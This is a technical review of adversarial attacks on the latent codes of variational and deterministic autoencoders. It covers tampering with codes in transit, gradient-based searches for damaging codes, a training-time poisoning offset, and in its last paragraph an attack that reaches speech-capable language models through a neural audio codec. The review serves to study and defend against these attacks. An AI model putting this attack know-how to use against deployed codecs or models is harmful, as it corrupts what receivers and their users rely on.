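# Adversarial attacks on the latent codes of variational and deterministic autoencoders

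## What is a latent code, and who could tamper with it?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the data from that list. The encoder turns the input, x, into the list, which is called the latent code, z. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Engineers use autoencoders to shrink images, remove noise and generate new data. The encoder and decoder can run on different machines, in which case the code is sent over a network or stored on a disk before it is decoded. In a latent attack, someone works out a damaging change to the code and applies it during transfer or storage.

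An image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images, has 28 by 28 pixels, so x holds 784 brightness values. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, trained autoencoders that compress such an image into ten numbers. They allowed 30 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 128 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Ten numbers cannot store 784 independent values, so training pushes the encoder to keep what distinguishes one digit image from another, roughly which digit it is, how it slants and how thick the pen was. The decoder supplies the rest. If the numbers change on the way, a receiver who has only them and the decoder may see a different digit, or a smudge, and has no original to compare it with.

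### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder gives each input one code, but its training does not specify where in the latent space (the space of all possible codes) that code should lie. *A comparison of latent space modeling techniques in a plain-vanilla autoencoder setting* (Kächele, Coblenz and Grothe, 2025) turns trained autoencoders into image generators by fitting a statistical distribution to the codes of the training data, drawing new codes from it and decoding them. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling proposed in 2013, instead imposes a distribution on the codes during training.

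A VAE's encoder produces two lists for each input, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they define a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x), the posterior for that input. The model then draws the code at random:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ζ

Here ζ is a list of standard Gaussian noise values and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If one entry has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the same image may yield 1.03 on one pass and 0.92 on the next. Writing the draw this way (the "reparameterisation trick") keeps all the randomness in ζ, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result.

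Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

The first is the reconstruction error. It measures how improbable the decoder makes the original image, on average over codes drawn from the posterior. If the decoder's output distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, this comes down to the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It compares the posterior with the prior p(z), the distribution that the codes should resemble, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry. For that prior the divergence has a closed form:

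KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the entries of the code

The entry with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a KL term of about 2.31. Widening σ to 0.5 reduces the term to 0.82. At μ = 0 and σ = 1 it is zero, but the entry is then noise and carries no information about the image. Training therefore reaches a compromise between good reconstruction, which favours narrow posteriors that are well separated, and the KL term, which draws all of them towards the same broad distribution around the origin.

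Anyone can draw a code from a VAE's prior and decode it, which may produce a plausible new image. Lu and Chen also credit the VAE with smooth interpolation between examples. Neither property is guaranteed at every point in the latent space, and an attacker can search for points where one fails.

### The deterministic autoencoder

A deterministic autoencoder (DAE) has no sampling step. Its encoder outputs z directly, so the same image always gets the same code. (Elsewhere, DAE often means "denoising autoencoder", a different model.) For the model to remain a generator, its codes as a group must still resemble the prior. The KL term above cannot enforce this because a single code has no spread, and −ln σ² grows without limit as σ goes to 0. The regulariser, the part of the loss that shapes the codes, must instead be computed over a whole batch of codes.

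Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such regulariser. For each batch of codes the training program draws an equally large set of random vectors s from the prior and asks whether the two sets look alike. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is high when two vectors lie close together and near 0 when they lie far apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(z, s)

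The first two averages measure how close the points within each set are to one another, and the last measures how close the points in one set are to those in the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel, apart from sampling error.

The Shapiro–Wilk test (SWT) is a classical statistical test of whether a sample is Gaussian. It sorts the sample and compares the sorted values with the average sorted values of a Gaussian sample. The result, W, is close to 1 when they agree, so the loss includes the term 1 − W. The classical W depends only on the shape of the sample, so shifting or stretching all the values doesn't change it. Lu and Chen use a published extension of the test.

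Lu and Chen use each regulariser in two models. Their MMD-VAE still produces μ and σ and samples its code, but an MMD penalty replaces the KL term. Their MMD-DAE has the same architecture and objective and differs only in the encoder's output. The SWT pair is built the same way. Any difference in robustness within a pair should therefore come from the sampling. However, the KL term penalises a narrow posterior on each image separately, and a batch penalty does not, so training can shrink σ in an MMD-VAE and bring it close to its deterministic counterpart. The standard KL-trained VAE has no deterministic counterpart in this scheme.

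Other deterministic designs include the adversarial autoencoder, which trains a second network to distinguish codes from samples of the prior and penalises the encoder when that network succeeds. The regularised autoencoder of Ghosh and colleagues (2020) is called deterministic because of its encoder, but its training still adds noise to the code before decoding, with a variance fixed in advance.

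### One name for two attacks

The usual threat model comes from *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017). Two people exchange images through a shared VAE, and the sender transmits only the latent code z to save bandwidth. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but "no direct control over the bytes" on the line. The attacker can, however, supply an image, for example a kitten picture posted on a web page with its pixels faintly altered. If the sender likes the picture and encodes it, the receiver decodes the result and sees something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

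In one version of this attack, the attacker picks a target image, computes its code, and adjusts the kitten's pixels until the encoder's output is close to that code. Kos and colleagues call this a latent attack, and "latent space attack" has become a common name for it in the VAE literature. Despite these names, it is an input attack, because the attacker changes the image before encoding and affects the code only through the encoder.

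Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, took over the sender and the receiver and moved the attacker onto the line between them, where the attacker rewrites the code itself. Lu and Chen place theirs in the same spot. In symbols, with enc and dec for the two halves of the network:

- Input attack aimed at a code: find x′ close to x such that enc(x′) is close to a chosen code.
- Latent attack: find z within a distance ε of the original code z₀ such that dec(z) differs as much as possible from dec(z₀).

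The second line is Lu and Chen's untargeted form, in which the attacker seeks any damage. In their targeted form, the attacker wants dec(z) to resemble a chosen picture, which was all black in their experiments. ε limits the size of the attacker's change.

In an input attack, the attacker can reach only the codes that the encoder assigns to images near x, so an encoder that is insensitive to small pixel changes weakens the attack. A latent attacker bypasses the encoder, and the attack's success then depends on how the decoder behaves around z₀. Kos and colleagues remark that similar codes should produce similar outputs in a well-trained VAE. A latent attacker looks for similar codes whose outputs differ.

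The perturbation budgets differ too. A limit on pixel changes has an obvious meaning because a person looking at the picture might notice them, but people don't look at latent codes. Lu and Chen point out that their attack intensity no longer corresponds to any scale of image pixels. In practice, either a statistical check on incoming codes or, over radio, the transmitter's power limits a latent attacker.

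Creswell and colleagues tested their version of the attack on a VAE for CelebA faces with two labels, smiling and not smiling. They learned a single vector Δz that an attacker can add to almost any code to flip the label. When they attacked a VAE trained without labels, a separate classifier rated the faces switched to "smile" as smiling with an average confidence of 0.98, against 0.79 for unaltered reconstructions of smiling people. Creswell and colleagues concede that this higher confidence could reveal the attack. Their experiment dates from 2017, so Lu and Chen overstate the novelty of their own work when they call it the first study of the adversarial robustness of generative autoencoders in the latent space. The newer part of their work is the comparison of variational with deterministic models.

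### Where codes are exposed

Learned image compression is the most obvious place to look for tampering with latent codes. A learned codec is essentially an autoencoder with an extra stage that rounds the code and packs it into a bitstream. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a review of the field, treats robustness as a deployment question, now that such codecs are becoming part of larger visual-processing systems. But it defines an adversarial example as a bounded change to the image, and most of the attacks it lists are input attacks. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) rules out attacks on the latent code by assuming that a trusted third party compresses, stores and transmits the image, so no one in the middle can alter the latent representations. That assumption is legitimate for a paper about input attacks, but it means the defence has no bearing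 on a codec whose files are handled by untrusted parties.

*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) applies the kitten scenario to actual compression models. Its attack, again an input attack, alters an image until its compressed bitstream is identical to that of a different target image, so the decoder produces the same output for both. The tests used CelebA, ImageNet and Kodak images at 256 by 256 pixels, with up to 5,000 search steps on one family of codecs and 20,000 on another.

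Stored codes raise the same issue as transmitted ones, except that the encoder and decoder are separated by time rather than distance. Kos and colleagues imagine a surveillance system that keeps its video in compressed form until another program analyses it. Their attacker still alters the picture rather than the code. An intruder with write access to the disk could edit the codes directly, but this remains hypothetical, and neither Kos and colleagues nor Lu and Chen tried it on a real archive.

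In split computing, a phone or sensor runs the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate features to a server, which runs the rest. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can reconstruct the input images from these features, using fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features for training and no access to the network's internals. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) considers an attacker who collects features in transit, learns to produce altered ones, and substitutes them so that the server reaches a confident wrong answer. Its tests covered the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG19 and MobileNet. Because these systems have no decoder that rebuilds an image from the features, the results support the claim that such a link is open to tampering but provide little evidence about autoencoders.

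### Attacks on semantic communication

Most of the recent work concerns semantic communication, in which a neural encoder transmits the features a receiver needs for some task instead of an exact copy of the bits. Its main technique is deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC). The encoder maps an image directly to radio symbols, the decoder maps the noisy received symbols to an image, and the two are trained together through a simulated radio channel. The transmitted signal is therefore a latent code, and anyone with a transmitter can add something to it. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) distinguishes source-domain attacks, which change the data before encoding, from channel-domain attacks, which change the transmitted signal, and also allows for both at once. The two types correspond to input attacks and latent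 attacks, respectively.

Semantic communication is still mostly a future technology, so most attacks on it target research prototypes or simulations of them. According to Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, the first technical report on 6G from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, includes two semantic communication use cases.

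Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, give the clearest example of a man-in-the-middle attack. Their attacker intercepts the code, rewrites it and passes it on, so that a picture of a cat arrives as a picture of a tiger. They edit the code with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that follows a text prompt, or adjust the code step by step until the decoded picture matches the prompt. Random noise would only make the picture blurred or grainy, which a receiver would notice. They ran both attacks over a simulated, error-free digital link and show example images of plausible tigers, ships and green apples, but give no success rate. They also claim that the altered codes keep the statistics of unaltered ones, but their evaluation reports no measurement of this. The four models they attacked build their codes from a fixed set of entries, unlike a VAE,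 which uses Gaussian codes.

*AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026) describes an attack by an insider, a relay station halfway between source and destination that receives the signal, processes it and sends it on. A hostile relay adds a learned disturbance to the signal it forwards, then rescales the total so that its transmit power does not rise. In simulations with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, this made the destination's image classifier significantly less accurate, whether the signal was strong or weak relative to the noise. The destination also receives a direct copy of the signal that the relay cannot alter, but this copy is much weaker than the relayed one and evidently did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

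Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, simulate several attackers at once, each targeting its own receiver. Their stray signals add up and may reveal the attack, so one neural network sets the attackers' power levels and another shapes the disturbances to make the received signals look clean. The autoencoder here transmits one message from a fixed list, so a successful attack produces a wrong message rather than a spoiled picture.

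*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025) provides the best evidence that anyone could do this outside a simulator. Its attack used software-defined radios and targeted learned systems for sending images, video, speech and text. At the receiver, the hostile signal was 10 to 20 decibels weaker than the legitimate one, or between a tenth and a hundredth of its power. It still lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio by up to 8.04 decibels for images, which means about six times the squared pixel error, and by up to 8.29 decibels for video.

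This kind of hardware test is rare. *DeepGuard* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2025) says that studies of adversarial disturbances in DeepJSCC are limited mainly to numerical simulation, because an attacker who does not know how strongly the legitimate signal arrives at the receiver cannot easily choose the right power. It includes Magmaw among these studies, which seems unfair given Magmaw's radio experiments. *DeepGuard*'s own over-the-air tests concern eavesdroppers, who read the transmitted features without altering them.

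Zhang and colleagues dispute the premise that learned systems are more fragile than conventional ones. They compare DeepJSCC, a learned system, with a conventional system that compresses first and then adds an error-correcting code. In numerical experiments, an attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times more power to cause the same distortion in the learned system. They attribute this to training on noisy signals, which makes the decoder smoother. The ratio depends on how good the attacks are, since a better search could find a lower-power disturbance for either system. The result need not conflict with Xi and Zhu's tiger example, because Zhang and colleagues measure the power an attacker adds to the signal, and that measure doesn't apply to a man in the middle who replaces the code outright on a digital link.

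### What the attacker has to know

The studies of latent attacks grant their attackers very different powers.

| Study | What the attacker can do to the code | What the attacker knows about the decoder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creswell and colleagues | read and replace it | a classifier's verdict on decoded images | experiments on VAEs, no link |
| Lu and Chen | read it and change it within a budget | outputs by assumption, gradients in practice | experiments on VAEs and DAEs, no link |
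| Xi and Zhu | read and replace it | everything, since the codec is public | simulated digital link |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | receive a noisy copy and forward an altered one | all parameters of the receiver's classifier, while preparing the attack | simulated radio |
| Jiang and colleagues | add a signal to it | an "information-rich" worst case | simulated radio |
| Zhang and colleagues | observe the received signal and add to it | everything | numerical experiments |
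| Chang and colleagues | add a signal to it | only the general type of model | software-defined radios |

Anyone attacking a latent code must be able to change it. Reading the code first helps but isn't necessary. Chang and colleagues prepare a single perturbation in advance that works on whatever the victim sends.

The weakest useful access to the decoder is the ability to submit a code and see the output. A stronger kind is access to the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the damage grows when each entry of the code changes slightly. The distinction is not always clear in papers. Lu and Chen assume only that the attacker can obtain the codes and the decoder's output for any code, and state that the attacker need not know the decoder's structure. But their method, projected gradient descent, needs the gradient at every step. An attacker without the decoder's parameters would have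 to estimate it, for instance by changing one entry at a time and observing the output, which takes about ten extra queries per step for their MNIST models and 128 for CelebA. This is feasible, but they did not test it, so their results are best read as those of an attacker who has the decoder's parameters.

Much the same is true of LatentPoison. Creswell and colleagues write that they need only the encodings and a classifier's output, but the loss they minimise depends on the decoder and the classifier, and minimising it ordinarily uses gradients through both. Two of their three variants also learn the attack while the VAE is being trained. That requires involvement in building the model, which an attacker with access only to the channel does not have.

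This may matter little in practice if learned codecs follow the path of older ones. Sender and receiver must use matching networks, and Xi and Zhu expect standards bodies to fix one encoder and decoder for all devices, as they do for today's codecs. An attacker can then download the decoder like everyone else and compute its gradients. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* makes the same point by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A public design could still use a secret key to let the receiver check where a code came from, but Xi and Zhu find that current semantic communication frameworks have no mechanism for such a check.

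Keeping a decoder private does not rule out an attack. Chang and colleagues attacked a system without seeing its parameters or outputs. They trained substitute models on public data, computed a disturbance that harmed every substitute, and relied on it to harm the real system too.

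## How does an attacker find a damaging latent code?

An attacker who can change a latent code still has to choose which change to make. If each entry can only be raised by a fixed amount, lowered by that amount or left alone, a code of 10 entries allows 59,049 combinations and a code of 128 entries allows about 10⁶¹. Trying them all is infeasible for the larger code, so attackers treat the choice as an optimisation problem and use the decoder's gradients to guide the search.

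Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, define an adversarial attack as the search for a bounded change to an image that moves a network's output as far as possible. A latent attack has the same form, with the code in place of the image and the decoder in place of the network. Lu and Chen write the two versions as follows, where D is a measure of how far apart two images are and x_t is a picture of the attacker's choosing:

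- Untargeted: find the z that maximises D(dec(z), dec(z₀)), subject to ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε.
- Targeted: find the z that minimises D(dec(z), x_t), subject to the same limit.

Neither line includes the original image x. The attacker computes dec(z₀), the picture the receiver would have seen without interference, from the intercepted code and measures damage against it. Blur that the autoencoder itself introduces therefore doesn't count as damage. Lu and Chen use the mean squared error between pixels for D, but any other image comparison would work. For x_t they suggest an all-black or all-white picture, random pixels, or the original reconstruction with its colours reversed.

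### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method of optimisation under constraints that researchers took over for attacks on image classifiers. Applied to a code, it runs like this:

1. Choose a starting code z within the budget.
2. Decode z and compute D.
3. Compute the gradient g, the list of slopes of D with respect to each entry of z, by working backwards through the decoder.
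4. Move z a short distance α along g to increase D, or against g to decrease it.
5. If z has left the budget, move it back to the nearest permitted code (the projection).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on how the attacker measures the size of a change. A Euclidean budget limits the change's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under this budget, the attacker moves by α·g/‖g‖ and, if the total change is now longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε. A box budget lets each entry change by at most ε. The usual step is then α·sign(g), which moves every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection clips each entry to within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the box budget the common benchmark for image classifiers.

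If ε is 0.5 and two entries have changed by 0.6 and 0.3, the Euclidean projection shrinks the changes to 0.45 and 0.22. The box projection cuts the first change to 0.5 and keeps the second at 0.3.

### Why the untargeted attack needs a random start

The obvious place to start is the original code, but for an untargeted attack with squared error this fails. Write J for the decoder Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output pixel for a small change in each entry of the code. The gradient of the squared error is then

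g = 2 Jᵀ (dec(z) − dec(z₀))

At z = z₀, where damage is at its minimum, the bracketed term is zero, and so is the gradient for any decoder. An attacker who starts there and follows the gradient therefore never moves. A targeted attack avoids this problem because its bracketed term is dec(z₀) − x_t, which is nonzero unless the decoded image already matches the target.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) addresses the same difficulty in a method for training classifiers. The method looks for the small change to an image that most alters the classifier's prediction, but the gradient of the change in prediction is always zero at the original image. The method therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction and computes the gradient there. PGD attacks commonly use a larger random start. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020)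 describes a version in which the attacker adds uniform noise between −ε and +ε.

*Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (Osada, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) applies virtual adversarial training to the codes of a VAE instead of to images. The method scales a random unit vector to a length of about one millionth, adds it to the code, decodes the result and computes one gradient. It then rescales that gradient to the maximum allowed Euclidean length and adds it to the original code. Because the aim was to produce difficult training images for a classifier, the method maximises the change in the classifier's prediction rather than the change in the picture. A latent attacker needs the same search procedure.

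### A decoder with one sensitive direction

A linear decoder, dec(z) = Wz, with a 128-entry code shows why the gradient is useful. Its Jacobian is W, which stretches or shrinks the latent space separately along a set of perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are the singular values of W. If one singular value is 5 and the other 127 are 0.2, a unit step in the sensitive direction moves the output by 5, and a unit step in any of the others moves it by 0.2.

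With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the best attack spends everything on the sensitive direction and moves the output by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A change of the same length in a random direction divides its squared length, 0.25, about equally among all 128 directions. The mean squared movement of the output is then

(0.25 / 128) × (5² + 127 × 0.2²) = 0.0587

The square root is 0.24, so the deliberate change has about ten times the effect of a typical random change of equal size. Testing the decoder with random noise would make it look much safer than it is.

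The attacker doesn't need to know which direction is sensitive. A random unit vector has a component of about 0.09 (1/√128) along that direction. Up to a constant factor, computing the gradient multiplies each component by the square of its singular value, which is 25 for the sensitive direction and 0.04 for the others, so the sensitive component grows by a factor of 625 relative to each of the others. Rescaling this gradient to the budget gives a change that lies almost entirely along the sensitive direction and moves the output by about 2.50.

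The repeated version, called power iteration, converges to the most sensitive direction unless the random start is exactly perpendicular to it. It needs more repetitions when the largest singular value is closer to the others, though *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports that one repetition was enough for high performance on its classifier benchmarks.

Real decoders are nonlinear, and the Jacobian describes them only near z₀. Moving forwards along the sensitive direction may therefore do more harm than moving backwards, whereas in the linear example both do the same harm. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that the worst direction always comes as a plus and minus pair, and adds a check of which sign causes the larger change. With a large budget, the attacker also has to recompute the gradient along the way, as PGD does, because the direction that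 was most sensitive at z₀ may no longer be the most sensitive half a unit away.

### The shape of the budget

The same ε allows very different attacks under the two kinds of budget. Under a box budget, the attacker can change all d entries by ε, which moves the code to a corner of the box, a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the original code.

| Entries in the code | Farthest Euclidean change, Euclidean budget of 1 | Farthest Euclidean change, box budget of 1 |
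|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 128 | 1 | 11.3 |

A code drawn from a standard Gaussian prior typically lies about √d from the origin, which is roughly the value in the last column. A box budget of 1 therefore lets the attacker move a code about as far as it typically lies from the origin, which is hard to call a small perturbation. A Euclidean budget of 1 allows about a third of that distance when the code has 10 entries and less than a tenth when it has 128.

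The extra room does more harm when the sensitive direction is spread across many entries. Suppose the box budget in the example above is 0.5. If the sensitive direction coincides with a single entry, that entry can still change by only 0.5, and changing the other 127 increases the output's movement only from 2.5 to 2.74. If the sensitive direction has equal weight on all 128 entries, the attacker can move 5.66 along it, and the output moves by 28.3.

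Combining a sign step with a Euclidean limit can ruin an attack. Suppose the output is sensitive mainly to one of the latent code's 128 entries, and the attacker takes a sign step, then shrinks the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5. The sign step changes all 128 entries by the same amount, including the 127 that hardly matter. Even with the correct gradient, the attacker moves the output by only 0.24, the same as with a random direction.

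### Three VAEs under attack

In 2023, Lu and Chen ran both kinds of attack on three VAEs: the standard one with the KL term, the MMD-VAE and the SWT-VAE. They trained each on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA, with codes of 10, 30 and 128 entries respectively. All had the same architecture, an encoder with four convolutional layers and a decoder that mirrors it. The attacks used ten PGD steps with α = 1, on batches of eight images. The budget ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for the first two datasets, and from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 for CelebA.

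Lu and Chen compared the decoded pictures with the unattacked reconstructions using SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is higher when two pictures are more alike. LPIPS compares the responses of an image-recognition network to the two pictures, and is higher when they are less alike. Under the untargeted attack, SSIM fell and LPIPS rose as the budget grew, for all three models and on all three datasets. The curves for the three VAEs were clearly separated on MNIST, close together on FashionMNIST and overlapping on CelebA. No model was consistently the most robust. Lu and Chen also used their own summary score, AADDC, to compare the models under black-target attacks. The SWT-VAE scored best on MNIST with both SSIM and LPIPS, but on the other two datasets the best model differed between the two measures.

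In the targeted attack on the standard VAE for MNIST, the target was an all-black image. The digits faded as the budget ε rose, and at ε = 1 the decoder produced almost entirely black images. This target is fairly easy to reach because MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so the attacker only has to erase the strokes. Lu and Chen expect that other targets would also work, given the right picture and enough power, but they show no results for them.

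The paper's description leaves the size of the attack unclear. It defines the budget as a Euclidean distance, but its update formula takes sign steps and then applies "Clip", which normally limits each entry separately. If the attack did clip this way, the largest CelebA budget allowed every entry of the latent code to change by up to 2, for a Euclidean length of up to 22.6.

One of their observations fits the Euclidean reading better. They plot the average change in each of the ten MNIST entries at ε = 0.5 and call it tiny. Under a Euclidean limit, the average over the ten entries can't exceed 0.16. Under a box limit, sign steps of size 1 would have changed practically every entry by the full 0.5, which isn't tiny compared with 0.8, the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian entry. This is a hint at most, since the formula suggests a box limit.

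The step size is also a problem under either reading. A step of 1 is at least as large as every budget used on MNIST and FashionMNIST and half of the budgets used on CelebA. With a box of 0.5 or less, each step moves every entry with a nonzero slope to one side of the box, wherever it started. The search then visits only corners, and at most ten of the 1,024 corners of the box around a ten-entry code. Under a Euclidean limit, a sign step in ten dimensions has length 3.2. Shrinking the result to 0.5 leaves a direction that the latest signs largely determine, so most of the progress from earlier steps is lost.

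The formula also starts the search at the original code, where an untargeted attack with squared error has zero gradient. The attack evidently did move, so the implementation must have differed from the formula. Lu and Chen may have started the search from a fresh random draw from the posterior, as in the adversarial training procedure they set out later. That would provide the needed offset from the original code.

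These faults affect the estimate of how much damage a given budget permits much more than the conclusion that damaging codes exist. A code that decodes to a black square is damaging no matter how it was found, and a poor search can only miss more damaging codes nearby. The finding that small VAEs are vulnerable at budgets up to 1 or 2 therefore stands, but the exact position of the curves deserves little weight.

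Later work has extended the targeted attack to larger models. Xi and Zhu, in December 2025, attacked codecs for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and replaced the target picture with a sentence. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into a shared space, where a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. Their loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the decoded picture and a text such as "A photo of a tiger", and each step moves the code against the gradient of that loss:

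z ← z − η ∇(1 − cos(decoded picture, text))

Here η is a small step size. The update has no projection and no ε, so nothing keeps the code near the original. The resulting dogs and tigers show that an attacker can steer the decoder, but not how small a change would suffice. The linear example also suggests that random noise only spoiled the pictures, and never turned a cat into a tiger, because most of its length lies in directions that don't help the attacker.

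### One offset for every face

PGD runs a new search for every code. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell and colleagues search once for an offset, Δz, that works on almost any code, so the attacker doesn't need to search again while a code is in transit. Adding Δz to a face's code makes the face smile, and subtracting it removes the smile.

To find Δz, they minimise

classification error towards the opposite label + ‖Δz‖

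over many training faces. The first term falls as the classifier becomes surer that the decoded face has the wrong label. The second keeps the offset small. This penalty takes the place of a fixed budget, so an attacker can't read off in advance how large the offset will be. Creswell and colleagues tried two ways of measuring it. The Euclidean length gives an offset spread over the code's 200 entries, and the sum of absolute values gives one concentrated in fewer entries.

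They compared three situations. In the first, the VAE had already been trained, without labels. In the second, the attacker learned Δz while the VAE was still training ("poisoning"). In the third, the VAE's training also rewarded reconstructions that a classifier labelled correctly. One might expect this to separate smiling from unsmiling codes and so make the attack easier. The table shows a classifier's average confidence in the intended label for the Euclidean version, alongside its confidence for ordinary reconstructions of people who really had that expression.

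| VAE | Ordinary smile | Changed to smile | Ordinary no smile | Changed to no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Offset learned during training | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Offset learned during training, with labels | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Access to the training process barely raised the attack's confidence, from 0.98 and 0.95 on the untouched VAE to 0.98 and 0.96 on the poisoned one. It did make the altered faces harder to tell from genuine ones by their scores. When the training used labels, faces changed to "no smile" scored the same as ordinary unsmiling faces. (Creswell and colleagues call the switch to "smile" the stealthiest in this group, but their figures show a difference of 0.11 for that switch.) The concentrated offset worked about as well, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.96 on the already trained VAE.

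The high numbers are limited evidence because Creswell and colleagues kept only 100 of the roughly 200,000 images for testing and report average confidence, not the share of faces whose label flipped. However, they scored the results with a different classifier from the one that guided the search, so the effect of Δz was not merely due to one classifier's quirks.

Creswell and colleagues attribute one vector's success on many faces to the nearly linear structure of a VAE's latent space. If the codes between an unsmiling face and a smiling one decode to a gradual transition, then the vector from one to the other is a "smile direction" and may work on other faces too. Multiplying the code's entries instead of adding to them was less successful in their experiments, which fits this explanation. If so, LatentPoison exploits the regularity that makes a VAE useful for editing pictures, while the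 untargeted attack uses PGD to find places where a small change in the code has an unexpectedly large effect. An attacker could therefore add a smile even if the decoder had no such places.

### Searching a latent space to fool another network

In much recent work, the attacker uses an autoencoder to attack someone else's classifier. Guo and colleagues use the term "latent-space attacks" for all attacks that alter a model's internal representations to make adversarial examples. For the classifier, these are input attacks, because it receives an ordinary image and no one tampers with a code in transit. But the attacker searches through a decoder, so the results give some evidence of how readily gradients lead to useful codes.

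Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode a photograph with the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and adjust its code until the decoded picture fools a classifier to which they have full access. They then show the picture to other classifiers that played no part in the search. Each of the 150 steps does the following:

1. Decode the code and make four randomly resized and cropped copies of the picture.
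2. Compute the classifier's average error on the copies.
3. Add a penalty for every pixel that differs from the original by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. Adjust the code to raise the error and lower the penalty.

Every tenth step, the attack also slightly blurs the accumulated change to the code, which suppresses visible artefacts. The copies prepare the attack for the resizing that most classifiers apply to their input. The penalty replaces PGD's projection because the attack searches over codes, but the limit applies to pixels. Clipping the image and encoding it again would disturb the code, and clipping the code has no fixed effect on the pixels.

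The attack was tested with 1,000 images on nine classifiers, including the one used in the search. Its average success rate was 89.9% when the search used ResNet-50, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. The best rival attacks reached 83.4%, 90.6% and 79.3%. Excluding ResNet-50 itself from the ResNet-50 average lowers it from 89.9% to 88.7%. The attack had its largest advantage on vision transformers, whose design differs most from the three search classifiers. When the search used ResNet-50, it fooled them 86.5% of the time, against 72.8% for the best rival. Some rivals did better on classifiers closer to the one used in the search. Defences that try to clean an image before classifying it, or that train the classifier on attacked images, reduced the attack's success rate, but it still averaged at least 70.8% over five defences. The strongest rival averaged 47.9% in the same test.

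Shaar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the decoder, which turns a small change in the code into changes across broad, smooth areas of the picture. Such changes survive resizing and cleaning better than fine pixel noise, and their frequency analysis supports this explanation. Part of the lead probably also comes from the latent search making larger changes than most of its competitors. If no pixel changes by more than 16 levels, a picture's peak signal-to-noise ratio can't be below 24.05 decibels. Their attacked images average 22.3 decibels with ResNet-50 and 18.8 with VGG-16, so many of them must exceed the limit, while the pixel-based rivals all average between 24.9 and 27.8. The penalty discourages large changes without preventing them, and varying the nominal limit from 4 to 32 levels left the success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5% to 89.9%.

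In a small study, the eight participants usually noticed the changes. They judged 19% of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the untouched ones. The attack took 38 seconds per image, while most of the attacks it was compared with took under five.

Shaar and colleagues ran an ablation test, removing parts of the method in turn, which shows how well the search works on its own. Passing an image through the VAE without changing its code fooled the classifiers 10.2% of the time. Optimising the code with no copies, penalty or blurring raised this to 96.8%, higher than the complete method's 89.9%, but made the picture worse. So plain gradient steps on the code of a large modern VAE are enough to find a damaging code. The method sets no limit on how far the code can move, so these results don't show how large a change was needed.

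Two audio attacks from 2026 control the change in the latent space. *CodecAttack*, the method in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), alters the codes of the neural audio codec EnCodec within a budget ε and decodes them into a sound file aimed at a language model that accepts speech. It alters the continuous codes, before EnCodec rounds them to its fixed set of entries. Ordinary attacks on the waveform tend to fail once a codec compresses the file, because compression removes the parts of the sound they depend on. A codec is built to preserve the kind of changes made among its own codes, but the search must still include compression at several bitrates for the attack to survive it reliably.

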